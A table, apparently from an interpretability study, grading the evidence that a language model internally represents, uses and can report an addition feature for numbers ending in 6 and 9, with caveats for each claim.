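| Content is present | Yes, to the replacement model | A feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 | The replacement model is an imperfect copy |
| Content is used | Yes, in the case tested | Swapping in the feature for 9 + 9 changes 1995 to 1998 | One citation, and no swap that should leave the year unchanged |
| Content is available | Probably | 4 + 5 feeds a multiplication, and Llama-3.1-8B turns inserted sums into months | The multiplication rests on a graph of a different sum, and many models fail when numbers are written as words |
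| Content is reportable | Not established | The model correctly writes that 6 + 9 is 15 | No experiment links those words to the feature |
| Procedure is present | Not established | The graph shows the steps but no signal that represents the method | If the method never varies, a probe has nothing to predict |
| Procedure is used | Not established | Interventions changed digits and estimates, not a signal for the method | There is no known signal to replace |
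| Procedure is available | Not established | No known computation uses the method as a premise | This reflects a lack of tests, not failed ones |
| Procedure is reportable | Not established, with some evidence against | The model described carrying the 1 | One reply to a question that it may have taken as a request for the usual method |
| Tacit knowledge that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 | Probably | The same feature serves plain sums, citations and measurements | Only the citation has a published swap, and a more general mechanism may lie behind the feature |
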